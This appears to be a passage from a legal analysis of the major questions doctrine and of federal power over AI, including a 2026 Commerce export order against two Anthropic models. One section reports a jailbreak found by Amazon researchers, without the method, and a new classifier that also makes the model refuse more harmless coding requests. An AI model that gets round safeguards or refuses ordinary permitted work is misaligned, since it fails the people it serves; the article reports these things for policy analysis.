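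### What the doctrine required by 2023

The Supreme Court formally adopted the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets EPA set limits that reflect the "best system of emission reduction", and EPA had read those words as allowing it to push the country's electricity supply away from coal. The Court accepted that the words could have that meaning. But it held that an agency claiming so much power must point to "clear congressional authorization", and that EPA could not. EPA had relied on a little-used section of the Act and had never used it on this scale. Congress had also repeatedly declined to pass a similar program.

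The Biden administration tried to cancel about $430 billion in student debt under a statute that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court held that this power did not clearly include canceling debt on that scale. It rejected the government's argument that judges should read emergency statutes generously because nobody can foresee what an emergency will require.

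After these cases, a judge must first decide whether an agency's claim of authority is extraordinary enough for the doctrine to apply. If it is, the agency needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a general phrase. The doctrine changes the outcome only when the agency would otherwise have won.

A large rule can still survive. In January 2022 the Court blocked a rule from the Labor Department's workplace safety agency that would have required 84 million workers to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested regularly. On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, it upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of health care workers. Neither statute mentioned vaccines, but the health department already set safety conditions for hospitals, while the workplace agency had never adopted a broad public health rule. An AI rule has a better chance if it resembles work the agency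 already does.

### The tariff decision

The latest and most confusing statement of the doctrine is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had used IEEPA, the emergency statute on dealings with foreigners, to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods was 145 percent for a time. The statute lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, but it does not mention tariffs.

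On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6-3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Because only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion, it is a plurality opinion and does not bind lower courts.

Roberts thought the president was claiming an extraordinary power. When Congress had delegated power over tariffs in other statutes, it had used words such as "duty" and had usually capped the rate or the duration. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century. The government had also boasted that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, far more than the sums at stake in earlier major questions cases.

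Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result by reading the statute in the usual way. IEEPA lists nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of transaction, such as "acquisition" and "importation", which combine into 99 possible powers. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so Kagan doubted that the one at issue did. She maintained her objection from earlier cases that the Court was using the doctrine to override the best reading of a statute.

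Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch said it protects Congress's constitutional role as lawmaker, so an official who claims an extraordinary power must show that a statute clearly grants it, even if the most natural reading of the statute favors the official. He traced the idea to cases such as a 1786 English decision that a cutlers' company could not seize a member's badly made forks because Parliament had not expressly given it that power.

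Barrett sees the doctrine as part of reading words in context. In *Nebraska* she had imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. A babysitter who takes them on a two-day trip to an amusement park, with a night in a hotel, has probably gone too far, even though the children had fun. Gorsuch replied that the trip seems wrong only because the babysitter is acting for somebody else. If one parent had left the children with the other, the same trip might be fine. Barrett answered that if the Constitution lets Congress give a power away, the Court should not get in the way.

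This disagreement could decide whether a court upholds an AI rule. Barrett would accept "less obvious" clues that Congress meant to grant a power, so even if the statute's text was general, an agency could perhaps persuade her with a long record of similar rules under the same statute. Gorsuch would want the statute to grant the power in specific words.

Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He agreed that the tariffs were a major question but thought IEEPA authorized them clearly enough. He considered four factors from earlier cases: whether the executive was putting an old statute to a surprising new use, how it had read the statute in the past, whether the action fit its expertise, and whether the wording was obscure. He found that all four favored the president, partly because President Nixon's lawyers had defended a 10 percent tariff in the 1970s under an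 earlier statute with the same words. Gorsuch weighed the same factors and thought only expertise favored the president.

### Does the doctrine apply to foreign affairs?

Kavanaugh also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs statutes. Congress deliberately gives presidents wide discretion in dealing with other countries, he wrote, so a judge who demands a clear statement will misread what Congress meant. He pointed out that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to such a statute. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) agreed with him on this point.

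Roberts replied that the exception made little sense for tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. He did not decide whether it covers other foreign affairs powers. Gorsuch suggested that the doctrine may have less force where the president has some constitutional authority of his own, for example as commander in chief. Kavanaugh thought courts could not apply that test consistently, because nobody has settled which powers the president holds independently.

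The dispute matters for AI because several of the strongest existing powers come from national security statutes. The three dissenters would not apply the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, and Kagan's group does not use it. If nobody changes position, six justices would read such a statute without requiring extra clarity from Congress. They could still rule against the government, as Kagan's group did on tariffs.

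Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, applied Gorsuch's approach to several technology powers. He found that the president has a plausible claim to control exports of chips with clear military uses, but a much weaker claim over exports of civilian technology. In his view, the president has almost no independent claim to decide which foreign companies Americans may invest in, because those rules mainly govern what Americans do with their own money. A rule on how an American company trains a model in an American data center would be even further from foreign affairs. Del Terzo chose Gorsuch's approach because it yields clearer predictions than Barrett's, but he accepts that hers may prevail.

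### Narrower, weaker or in disarray

In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky argues that the decision keeps the doctrine within fairly tight limits. By his count, at least five justices and probably six would apply it, if they applied it at all, only to a claim of power that meets three conditions:

- it is unheralded, meaning that officials have not used the statute this way before;
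- it is transformative, meaning that it would change the agency's role;
- it has great economic and political significance.

Sarinsky's institute had filed a brief asking the Court to clarify the doctrine, so he is not a neutral observer. His count also includes Kagan's three votes, although she rejects the doctrine. The count still works as a prediction, because those three justices would not use the doctrine against a rule just because it was expensive. Kavanaugh's group probably would, since he treats significance alone as enough to require clear authorization. Gorsuch wrote in 2022 that political significance or "billions of dollars" in private costs could be enough, but he joined Roberts's opinion in full.

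Sarinsky also suggests that as many as eight justices, including Kavanaugh's group, treat the doctrine as an aid to finding a statute's best meaning, not as a weight against the government. That count is harder to accept, because Kavanaugh called the doctrine a "thumb on the scale" and distinguished it from routine interpretation. Sarinsky's minimum of five is more believable, though it depends on counting Roberts, who repeatedly quoted Barrett's earlier opinion but still required "clear" authorization.

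Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University, thinks the tariff case weakened the major questions doctrine. In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, he notes that Kagan rejected the tariffs for essentially the same reasons as Roberts without using the doctrine, and that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he needed it. Levin also calls Barrett's support for the doctrine "nominal at best" now that she describes it as ordinary interpretation. But Kavanaugh was confident that a majority would have upheld the tariffs without the doctrine. If he is right, the doctrine decided one of the most expensive cases in the Court's history.

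A third view is that nobody can tell what the doctrine now means. Troutner (2026), in *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, finds a different version in each of the case's seven opinions and expects lower courts to choose among them, as some have begun to do. One Ninth Circuit judge seemed to read the decision as requiring a clear statement. A federal trial court in Pennsylvania used the doctrine against the administration's policy of detaining undocumented immigrants without bond hearings.

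Sarinsky is probably the best guide to how the Supreme Court would vote on an AI rule. But a trial or appeals judge would hear the case long before the Supreme Court did, and could suspend the rule while the case continued. Troutner's account is more realistic for those courts, so an agency should write its rule to survive Gorsuch's version of the doctrine as well as Barrett's.

### Who should decide about AI

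Before the tariff case, a Brookings Institution commentary warned that the doctrine threatens AI regulation. Congress wrote most of the available statutes before frontier models existed, so almost any use of them to regulate AI will look new. The industry is so large that lawyers can call most rules for it economically significant. And a court could treat the lack of a general AI safety law as a sign that Congress has kept the decision for itself.

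Kagan made the broader case against the doctrine in her *West Virginia* dissent. She wrote that members of Congress often know too little to regulate a subject sensibly and cannot anticipate how circumstances will change, so they delegate to people who know more. This argument fits AI well, because a law that named the dangerous abilities of 2023's models would already be out of date.

Gorsuch's defense of the doctrine also applies to AI. He compares Congress to someone who hires an agent. An ordinary employer can dismiss an agent who claims too much power, but once a court has found a power in a vague statute, Congress cannot easily take it back, because the president can veto the attempt and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. He adds that laws that must win broad support tend to last, so people can plan around them.

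The tariff case shows that presidents as well as agencies can lose under the doctrine, so it might also help limit government misuse of AI. When the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, for example, the company could have argued that Congress never clearly gave the president that power.

Gorsuch's argument is much stronger for a power to stop or commandeer a technology than for a power to ask questions about it. If an agency misuses the answers to a survey, Congress can cut the money for the next one, and the developers can keep working in the meantime.

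### Three AI rules under the doctrine

Suppose that an agency adopts one of three rules, and the developers sue. The table applies Sarinsky's three conditions to each.

| Rule and statute | Unheralded? | Transformative? | Significant? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest training runs (Defense Production Act, section 705) | Partly | No | No | Doctrine does not apply |
| Safety tests before release (FTC Act, section 5) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Struck down unless narrow |
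| License to train (Defense Production Act, Title I) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Struck down |

#### Reports on the largest training runs

If Commerce required every company planning one of the largest training runs to report it each quarter, along with any safety test results, much as it proposed in 2024, developers could argue that a permanent duty is new. The department has mostly used section 705 of the Defense Production Act for one-time surveys. But collecting facts about an industry would not change the department's role.

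Commerce estimated that all respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year. Even at $500 an hour, that would cost only $2.5 million. The student debt plan in *Nebraska* would have cost 172,000 times as much.

The developers would reply that AI is one of the most important political subjects in the country. That argument should fail, because Roberts measured the significance of the authority the president claimed, and a power to ask 15 companies for information is modest regardless of the subject.

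The rule would have a good chance of surviving even if a judge applied the doctrine. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation", which is as close to specific authorization as any existing statute comes. The developers would have a better argument that doesn't rely on the doctrine, which is that the reports do not really serve the Act's defense purposes.

#### Safety tests before release

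An FTC rule might forbid companies to release a frontier model to the public until it has passed tests for hacking ability and knowledge of biological weapons. The FTC's data security settlements each bound a single company, and the agency has never required a whole industry to test its products before selling them. Such a rule would make the FTC, which mostly pursues companies after they mistreat customers, more like the FDA.

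Even if the tests themselves were cheap, a delay could be expensive. A developer that would earn $2 billion a month from a model would lose about $3 billion in revenue if testing held it back for six weeks. Sarinsky points out that a few billion dollars is little in an economy of more than $30 trillion, so a judge might not find the rule significant on cost alone. The judge would find it harder to deny the political significance of deciding which AI models the public may use.

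So all three conditions are probably present, and the words "unfair or deceptive" do not clearly authorize an agency to require approval before sale. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would have good reason to vote against the rule. So would Kavanaugh's group, because the foreign affairs exception would not cover a rule on American products sold to Americans.

The FTC would at least avoid a problem the FDA faced with cigarettes. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a product to be safe for its intended use, and FDA officials had told Congress in 1972 that cigarettes could never meet that standard. An AI developer might also find it impossible to prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so a testing rule under that statute could amount to a ban. Under section 5's unfairness test, the FTC could cite the benefits of some risky models to justify allowing them on the market.

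A narrower rule would be much more likely to survive a major questions challenge. Suppose the FTC required companies that market companion chatbots to children to test whether the chatbots encourage self-harm. The agency is already studying these chatbots, and protecting children from harmful products is close to its usual work. This rule would look more like the vaccine requirement for health care workers, which the Court upheld, than like the one for 84 million workers.

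Even a court victory might not last. About a year after the high-tar cigarette petitioners won their case, Congress changed the law and undid the win. AI developers would lobby Congress to do the same if a court allowed the FTC to test every frontier model.

#### A license to train

Suppose the Commerce Department barred companies from starting very large training runs without a license, relying on the power in Title I of the Defense Production Act to "allocate" materials, services and facilities. No president has used the Act this way. The rule would turn a power to direct supplies toward national defense into a power to decide who may build the most capable AI models, and it could stop a company's main business.

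The text is also a poor fit. Allocating data centers means deciding who gets to use them, and a licensing rule under which nobody gets a license is a ban. In 1994, the Court held that the FCC could not use its power to "modify" rate-filing requirements to end rate regulation for much of the telephone industry. Commerce would be stretching "allocate" at least as far if it used that power to impose a ban.

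The foreign affairs argument would probably not save this rule. Kavanaugh stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods produced in America, whereas a training license would apply mainly to American companies operating in the United States. Commerce could point to foreign spies or military uses of AI, and Gorsuch might be open to that argument for models built for weapons, but most frontier models are general commercial products. Kagan's group might not reach the doctrine, since the ordinary meaning of "allocate" is already a serious problem for the government. The June 2026 export order raises different questions because it rested on a statute about exports.

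#### Making the safest rule safer

The reporting duty is the safest of the three because it requires little of the companies and the statute expressly grants the power it uses. Commerce could make it safer still by surveying frontier developers once, and again a year or two later, before writing a permanent rule. The department would then have a record of using section 705 in nearly the same way, and developers would find it harder to call the rule unheralded.

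An agency would do better to wait until Congress passes a law that mentions testing before it issues a testing rule, unless the tests closely match its existing work. It would be unwise to rely on any current statute to require a license to train AI models.

### Can an agency cite the doctrine to refuse?

An agency may cite the doctrine to deny a petition, but judges will decide for themselves whether it applies. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court refused to let EPA use the tobacco decision this way, because limits on greenhouse gases would not have banned cars and did not conflict with any later law. EPA is relying on the doctrine again in its 2026 repeal of the endangerment finding, so the courts may soon return to the question.

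An agency can cite the major questions doctrine to refuse a rule only if that rule would itself trigger the doctrine. Courts would probably uphold a refusal on this ground if the petition asked the agency to require licenses for training AI models. But the agency cannot use that objection to licensing to refuse a request for quarterly reports. A petitioner who wants both rules would therefore do better to file separate petitions, so that the agency has to justify each refusal on its own.

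Officials have some reason to cite the doctrine anyway, because it fits President Trump's 2025 presumption against stretching old statutes. But if they deny having a power, that denial could later count against an administration that wants to use it, as the FDA's disclaimers of authority over tobacco did.

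## The June 2026 export order: an agency claims power over AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department claimed authority over AI models, unlike the FEC with deepfakes. It used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote to control shipments of sensitive goods and technology, to restrict two AI models three days after their release. No agency had used export law this way before, and no court has ruled on whether Commerce had the power to do so.

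### A voluntary order, ten days earlier

President Trump had just chosen a voluntary approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order he signed on June 2, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

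Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the administration briefly considered a licensing regime before settling on this approach.

That disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 of the order preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that a company could enforce against the government. Commerce could therefore require a license under an older statute without violating the order, even though the order gave the department only what the Brennan Center called a consultative role in designing the tests.

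### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce's export control bureau, BIS, uses these letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for a specified export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Commerce had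 never used an is-informed letter so broadly.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a license to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

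Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is part of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces under the 2018 Act. It lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

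The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everybody. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Any AI service that does not verify its users' nationality would face the same choice, so a rule about foreigners can cut off Americans too.

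### Two accounts of the danger

The letter followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it could make a "cyber weapon" operable and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's account that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed a few minor, already known software flaws.

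Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

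Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

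Anthropic's account is more persuasive than the officials', even though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, because Anthropic named the models it used for comparison and outsiders could repeat the tests on them. Officials have offered conclusions without comparable detail. They may have had classified reasons, but neither the company nor the public can answer those.

### How the controls ended

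Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps, starting on June 26, when Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a license. His letter exempted the organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

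On the same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which describes this release without naming the company, reports that the developer limited it at the government's request. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models. No letter to OpenAI is public, but the company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, which must have made the request hard to refuse.

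Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely in a letter dated June 30. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the withdrawal as the end of an 18-day standoff. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the change to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

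By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. According to DW, Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them. Anthropic says it also promised to let the government test its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

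Those promises go further than the reporting rule Commerce proposed in 2024, because they let the government run its own tests. But they come from one company, and Anthropic has described them as voluntary collaboration.

### Can a prompt be an export?

To defend the letter as lawful, Commerce would have to show that the regulations cover the AI model, and that letting a foreigner type questions into it and get answers from an American server counts as an export. Export law covers commodities, software and "technology", which the 2018 Act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

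Commerce has a good argument on the first point for the model's weights. The weights are information, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 put some weights on the control list. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, so it could not rely on an existing list entry for these models. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights or source code, and did not identify any other item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

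The second point is harder for Commerce because an ordinary export means sending or taking an item out of the country. When a person in Canada uses Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border.

Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". An engineer in California who shows controlled designs to a visiting Chinese colleague may need a license for China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that under a 2016 BIS rule, a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item or merely having potential access to it isn't necessarily enough. Someone who chats with Fable 5 doesn't see its weights, design or code.

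| Foreign person | What the person receives | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Company abroad that gets a copy of the weights | The weights | An export, if the weights are controlled |
| Anthropic engineer in the US who works directly with the weights | The weights | A deemed export, if the weights are controlled |
| User in the US who sends prompts | Answers | Probably no release, so no deemed export |
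| User abroad who sends prompts | Answers | Probably no export, unless an answer is itself controlled technology |

#### The best case for Commerce

Commerce's most promising theory, which Rozenshtein sets out, is in the last row of the table. If Fable 5 gave a user abroad working instructions for attacking a power grid, those instructions might be information necessary to use hacking tools that the regulations already control. The user would plainly have received them, so nobody would need to argue about whether the weights were released. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, Commerce could say that it had to block all foreign access as a precaution.

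The theory has some force, because it concerns what crosses the border and why it is dangerous. But it justifies a ban only if the filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. It also fits the letter badly, because Lutnick restricted two models by name, even though most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with hacking. He did not mention dangerous answers or the controlled items they might help someone use.

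Commerce could also argue that access to a model can amount to access to its technology, because a rival laboratory can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself warned that the Chinese company DeepSeek and others were doing this, and government lawyers would quote those warnings.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the form into which a computer converts a programmer's source code. People can hardly read object code, but a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. The regulations still leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of this laborious extraction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.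 Distillation would also be a better reason to limit bulk querying than to cut off every foreign user.

#### The best case against

Commerce's biggest problem may be its own advisory opinions. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud computing industry has relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still posted on the BIS website after the letter went out. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, so a challenger could argue that Congress knew how BIS interpreted exports and did not change it. The government can make the same kind of argument for deemed exports, which BIS was also regulating before 2018.

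The letter's scope is another weakness. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, but Lutnick restricted every foreign person from every country, including a Canadian paralegal. Section 4817 isn't limited to particular countries, but it ties Commerce's controls to technologies identified through an interagency process with public comment. Kessler testified that the letter went through no interagency review and needed none. Unless Commerce could point to an earlier finding that covered these models, a challenger would have a strong argument that it skipped a required step.

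Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for widely disseminated software, which the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls a plausible defense. That seems a weaker argument, because the public could use Fable 5 but not get a copy of it.

#### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items that its rules already cover. Mayer Brown reads the bill as legislators' judgment that BIS needs more authority to do this. Rozenshtein similarly says the House felt the bill was necessary because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online.

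The bill is useful evidence but not conclusive. Only one chamber had passed it, legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power an agency may already have, and the Supreme Court gave such evidence little weight in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they come from the agency that now claims the power.

If enacted, the bill would remove Commerce's largest difficulty, because a prompt sent from abroad would no longer have to qualify as an export. Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item subject to its regulations.

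Under current law, Commerce would probably win if it restricted only the weights and the foreign employees who handle them. It would probably lose over the rules on ordinary users if a judge could interpret those rules freely, but a judge might not be able to. The major questions doctrine might not add much, because at least three justices would not apply it to a foreign affairs statute.

### Why the letter was hard to challenge

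Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts functions under the Act's export control provisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its sections on rulemaking, answering requests and judicial review. Commerce therefore did not have to invite comments before it sent the letter, and a court could not set the letter aside under the usual arbitrary-and-capricious test. The exemption also limits those who want more oversight. A safety group can ask BIS to control a dangerous model, but it has no right under the APA to petition for a rule or to receive an answer within a reasonable time.

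The exemption may even weaken *Loper Bright* here, because that decision rests largely on section 706, which the exemption covers. Government lawyers could therefore argue that judges owe BIS more deference than they owe other agencies. Challengers would reply that courts have always interpreted statutes, with or without section 706.

A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their statute. The Supreme Court kept the second kind of claim very narrow in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The challenger generally has to show that the agency did something a statute specifically prohibits, and the Court compared the attempt to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in football. The agency's reading of "release" might survive this test even if it is doubtful.

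#### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose startup that builds AI tools for lawyers, filed the case on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, the emergency statute on dealings with foreigners. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA protects from control. Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA, so that argument would have mattered mainly if the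 government had invoked that statute as a fallback.

Legion had a much easier case for standing than the safety groups and hospitals discussed earlier. It had lost a product it was paying for, and according to TechSpot, it told the court that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. The government could have argued that Anthropic, not Commerce, cut off American customers. But Anthropic had no other way to obey the order, so the cutoff was predictable, and a court could have restored the service by suspending the order.

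No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it could recur and always ends before a court can rule. This order might qualify because it lasted only 18 days and the agency can still issue another, but a small company that has regained access has little reason to pay to continue the case.

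#### A related case that did reach a ruling

Anthropic did win a ruling against the Pentagon in late August, when Judge Rita Lin struck down the department's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk and held that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation.

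Constitutional claims like that one survive the exemption in the export statute, so a developer that received an is-informed letter as punishment could bring one. Some of the evidence from June would support such a claim. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But the Amazon report gave Commerce a reason to act that was unrelated to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so a retaliation claim over the letter would have been harder to win than the one over the blacklist.

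### A fast power with no published standard

The letter was far faster than any route open to a petitioner. Commerce restricted both models three days after their release, whereas petitioners have waited years just for an explanation. Speed matters a lot when a dangerous model is already on sale. If Fable 5 had really been giving strangers a new kind of weapon, a rulemaking with public comment would have been too slow to help.

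Commerce published no test that a model had to pass, so Anthropic did not know what would get the controls lifted. Anthropic said on June 12 that officials had described only one potential jailbreak, and only verbally. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release any new models, because nobody yet knows how to make one that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic says the new classifier still lets the Amazon technique through in a small fraction of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker. Commerce must have decided that this was good enough, but other developers can't tell what standard it applied.

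The order also treated companies unevenly. Models from OpenAI and from China stayed available, although they could do what Fable 5 had done if Anthropic's tests are right. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone.

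The agency also faced few checks within the executive branch. Kessler explained that BIS does not need formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to issue an is-informed letter. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a license requirement on its own, though the other three departments would review license applications and have a say in whether to grant them.

The threat of another letter has also made the June 2 framework less voluntary than it looks. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not use the framework. He expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For developers, the result is fairly close to a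 preclearance requirement, which section 3(c) expressly does not authorize.

Commerce could use the same Act more fairly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control under a temporary category already in the regulations. Developers could then see whether their models were covered, and BIS would treat similar models alike. BIS would still need a sound answer on whether a prompt is an export.

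Even a well-drafted export control would leave much of the jurisdiction gap open. In the case of the American hacking model that never leaves its developer, Commerce could probably keep foreign engineers away from the weights, which none of the other statutes clearly allows. But American engineers could still use the model, and the control would not stop it from attacking someone else's network without instructions. Export law also does not obviously cover harm to users, such as a chatbot encouraging an American teenager to hurt herself.

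The executive can use this power when it chooses, but outsiders cannot trigger it. Although Anthropic had just lost two products to it, the company still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise concluded that Congress would have to supply standards if the government is going to switch models on and off.

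### The October task force

Trump returned to the subject in the fall but did not ask for such a statute. In late September he announced that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. He has called the accord "morally binding". On October 4 he created a task force named the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

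The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The period ends on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

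They told AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This is close to the reporting duty a petitioner might ask Commerce to impose, but a task force cannot make reporting legally mandatory just by announcing it.

Commerce could require the reports under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and Ferguson's agency, the FTC, could demand similar information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Unless one of them does, a developer that doesn't report a hacking incident breaks a promise to the president but may not be violating any federal reporting law.

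## State laws, and whether federal agencies can block them

Since January 2026, a California statute known as SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 add similar duties at the start of 2027. No federal statute requires as much, and the Trump administration has spent a year looking for ways to block state AI laws without waiting for Congress.

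### Why a state needs no delegation

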